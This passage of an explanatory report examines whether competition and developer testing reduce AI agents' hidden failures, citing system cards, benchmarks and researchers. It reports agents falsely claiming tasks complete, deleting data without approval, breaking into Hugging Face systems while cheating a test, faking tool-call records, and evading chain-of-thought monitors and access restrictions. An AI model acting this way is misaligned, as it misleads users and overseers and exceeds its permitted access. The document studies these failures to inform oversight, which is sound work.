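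Holding lawyers responsible makes sense because a lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies that its arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry into the law, and the lawyer can check the citations before filing. However, sanctioning the lawyer gives the AI developer no direct financial reason to prevent the next error. Bad publicity may put some pressure on developers, and lawyers may switch to products they consider safer. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools.

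A developer faces more legal risk when it publishes the false output itself. In 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI summaries for certain searches falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to Techdirt, the court held Google directly liable because it considered the summaries, unlike ordinary search results, to be Google's own content.

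Google's AI output caused harm directly, whereas the output of Feldman's AI tools reached the court through him. The publishers also knew the claims were false and had a strong reason to complain. They sent Google a formal demand to stop and went to court when it did not respond appropriately. A business that never sees a false summary about itself can't complain, even if the summary is driving customers away.

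## Do developers learn of hidden failures by other routes, and do these failures decline?

Developers find some hidden failures without help from users, by testing their models and having AI systems review records of real work. OpenAI cancelled the release of one model partly because it reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. Some hidden failures have become rarer in newer models, but progress has not been steady, and much of the evidence comes from tests the developers designed themselves.

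### Does competition reward fixing them?

One view is that competition will reduce hidden failures along with obvious ones. Customers want correct work, and they lose time and money when they find out that an agent wrongly reported a job as finished. A business can test several products before it buys one. Many hidden failures also become apparent eventually, and a developer can trace the cause without hearing about every case.

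The opposing view is that competition rewards developers for fixing only what customers notice. Ryan Greenblatt argues for a version of this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects and found that they often stopped early, oversold their work or played down problems. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, although the script had failed with error messages. Greenblatt discovered the failure only when he started using the machines.

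He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that a model aims to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. He suspects that training causes it, because graders can't easily check work on hard tasks and may reward work that only looks finished. In his experience, models are improving faster at making their output seem good than at making it good. This is one expert's impression, and he warns that his projects are harder and less closely supervised than typical use.

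Greenblatt also gives some of the best reasons to expect these failures to decline. False reports get in the way of commercial work and of AI research, which AI companies want to automate, so the companies have good reasons to reduce them. He expected fairly quick improvement on the failures that are easy to notice and measure. For tasks like his, he gave a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that even experts struggle to check.

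The disagreement therefore depends on whether fixing the failures people notice also fixes the ones they miss. A model that has learned to report failed software tests honestly might also admit to skipping half of a literature review. Or it might be honest only about the kinds of work its developer could check during training. Greenblatt is somewhat sceptical that commercial incentives alone will solve the problem for work that is hard to check, though he says he isn't sure.

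### How developers look for failures that users missed

OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation. It takes past conversations, removes the last reply from each, and has a new model write a replacement. Another AI model then labels any misbehaviour. The method can find a failure whether or not a user would have noticed it.

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), found that in simulated ChatGPT conversations, the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI played down an apparent rise in fabricated facts because they were very rare and the AI judge was less reliable at identifying them.

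These figures are forecasts. OpenAI's simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the rates in actual use by a factor of 1.5, slightly more than the predicted 30% improvement. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel out some of that error. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its previous forecasts against later outcomes because it had since changed the method.

Coding work is harder to simulate, because an agent's commands change files and the new model may issue commands that the old one never ran. OpenAI had an AI model imitate the results of those commands, using a copy of the code from the time of the original session. When another model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

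In simulated coding work by OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 did. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a company that gave its agents 4,000 tasks a day could expect about ten such cases.

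False reports are usually less severe than this, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such reports are. But while monitoring real staff work, OpenAI did find a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. After someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script had inserted the expected answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company has since extended this kind of monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools, and that this takes significant computing power. The monitoring could reveal failures that no customer reports.

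The monitoring relies heavily on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, but this reasoning may not reveal a false report. In tests with broken tools or impossible tasks, OpenAI found cases where GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final answer presented unverified work as complete. A monitor given only the reasoning missed these cases.

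Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the system cards for its Claude 5 models. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. A user who reads only the main agent's report would have no sign that those claims were unchecked.

### What outside testers add

Outside researchers can test whether a developer's fix has worked. OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. But when Smyth and colleagues later tested the GPT-5.6 models on OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. The OverclaimBench tasks were long but possible, so OpenAI's training may have taught models to admit when a task was impossible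 but not when they had skipped part of it.

Smyth and colleagues report that METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found more cheating on its hardest tasks and documented agents that had fabricated or misrepresented their accomplishments. Transformer reported that GPT-5.6 cheated so much that outside testers couldn't measure it.

Audits that compare an agent's report with its records also depend on those records being genuine. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They expected the scorer to inspect their records and experimented with ways to alter them. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records, METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are the entries that show what commands an agent ran.

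### Why test for failures that buyers can't see?

OpenAI says it tests whether its models deceive users because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because deception may be a sign that the model generally puts finishing a task ahead of safety. Both reasons apply even if users never notice the deception.

Developers also need to know what their own agents are doing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week later. The company then paused training of new models for two weeks and began monitoring agents more closely.

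Companies also want accurate reports from AI because they use it for their own research. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt said companies were trying especially hard to make AI good at AI research. He also described that research as fairly easy to verify, so the effort may do less to improve legal or medical advice, which is often harder to check.

Legal pressure on developers is weaker, at least over fabricated citations, because courts have mostly penalised the lawyers who filed them.

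Published audits can give companies a commercial reason to reduce hidden failures. Customers who can't spot false reports can still choose the product that makes fewer of them if somebody publishes reliable figures. Published failure rates would have favoured the better model in the earlier example of models A and B, where complaints favoured the worse one. Reviewers can also bring the results to buyers' attention. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, concluded from OpenAI's system card that GPT-5.6 Sol had "a lying problem" serious enough to cause practical concern.

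This works only if buyers can trust the figures and compare them across companies. Developers choose many of their own tests, and buyers can't compare products that were tested differently. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved much worse than their system cards had led him to expect. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual projects and part to Anthropic relying too much on its own measures and experience, but he suspects that commercial incentives or other biases may also have contributed.

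#### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, before customers could report any problems. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the scope a user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

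The decision probably had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

This is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes act on false reporting that its customers have not seen. But the model had also exceeded its authorised scope, which can cause damage that people notice. OpenAI might have released the model if false reporting had been the only problem.

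Another company might also have chosen differently. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that such decisions shouldn't be left to a private company. In August, OpenAI had paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. A company that stops to fix hidden failures therefore risks falling behind one that doesn't.

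### Do newer models do better?

OpenAI repeated some of its tests in successive system cards, which makes it possible to compare three generations of models.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in conversations where users had flagged a mistake | Slightly fewer | Substantially fewer |
| Repeats of the particular mistake the user had flagged | Significantly fewer | Significantly fewer |
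| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding by OpenAI staff | More | About 53% fewer cases flagged |

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the mistakes that users had flagged became much rarer, but factual errors overall fell only slightly. This could mean that OpenAI mainly fixes what users report. The same pattern could also appear without any such bias, because the test uses mistakes made by earlier models, and a new model that makes just as many mistakes will often make different ones.

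The fall in serious coding misbehaviour may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI identified these cases from the models' reasoning, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Much of its evidence for this comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flagged cases would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often.

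Two other tests support the view that GPT-6 Astra really improved, because they examined the models' reports to the user. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often.

These ratios don't show how common false reports are in ordinary use. A fourfold difference could mean a fall from 40% to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI also chose difficult coding tasks and ran both tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage deception.

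Some of the improvement seems to extend beyond the situations covered in training. After training Astra, OpenAI built a test of how models respond to warnings and access restrictions. Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. This is some evidence that fixing some failures also reduces others, but the test measured whether models obey restrictions, not whether they report their work honestly.

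But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, reported its actions less accurately than its predecessor, so greater ability doesn't ensure greater honesty. Smyth and colleagues also found this when they compared models from the same developer. The more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

Greenblatt adds that repeating the same tests can exaggerate progress. He thinks misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and those tasks change as models improve. A new model may report honestly on last year's hard tasks and still oversell its work on the harder ones that users now give it.

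### Fewer objections, but a larger share about false reports

In records of real coding sessions, the failures that developers noticed declined over time. Tang and colleagues estimate that pushback episodes per user message fell by 0.000264 a day between February 2025 and April 2026, or roughly 12 fewer episodes per 100 messages after about 450 days. But false reports made up a growing share of these episodes.

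False reports can account for a growing share of developers' objections without becoming more common. For example, if objections fall from 15 to 5 per 100 messages while the share about false reports rises from 20% to 27%, objections to false reports still fall from 3 to 1.35 per 100 messages.

Changes in how people used agents could explain much of both trends. There were 13.2 episodes per 100 messages when developers worked with an agent inside a code editor, and 5.1 when they used a command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks. Command-line sessions became more common later in the period. A complete switch from editors to the command line would have lowered the rate by about 8 episodes per 100 messages even if no agent had improved.

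False reports also made up a larger share of episodes at the command line (26.7%) than in editors (20.4%), so the same switch would have raised their overall share. Tang and colleagues found that the share rose within each group, but neither increase was statistically significant. The evidence for a growing share of broken instructions is stronger, because that increase was significant in both groups.

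Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more effectively than honest reporting, because automated tests can measure whether code works. This fits their finding that faulty code made up a shrinking share of episodes. But other explanations are possible, and an audit that checked random samples of reports at two dates could help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Share of reports that are false | Share of false reports that users notice |
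|---|---|---|
| Coding improved faster than honesty | Level or falling slowly | Little change |
| Agents took on longer tasks | Probably rising | Probably falling |
| Users became more wary | Little change | Rising |
| Training favoured less visible errors | Could rise or fall | Falling |

The last explanation matters most to the argument about markets, but it can't be tested with records of pushback, because they include only the false reports that developers noticed. If agents' false reports had become more convincing, developers would object less often, and the decline would look like progress.

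Researchers could test this by repeating Yang and colleagues' random audit on sessions from early 2025 and late 2026 and recording which false reports the users noticed. They would need to compare tasks of similar length and difficulty, because a more honest agent could look worse if users had given it harder work.
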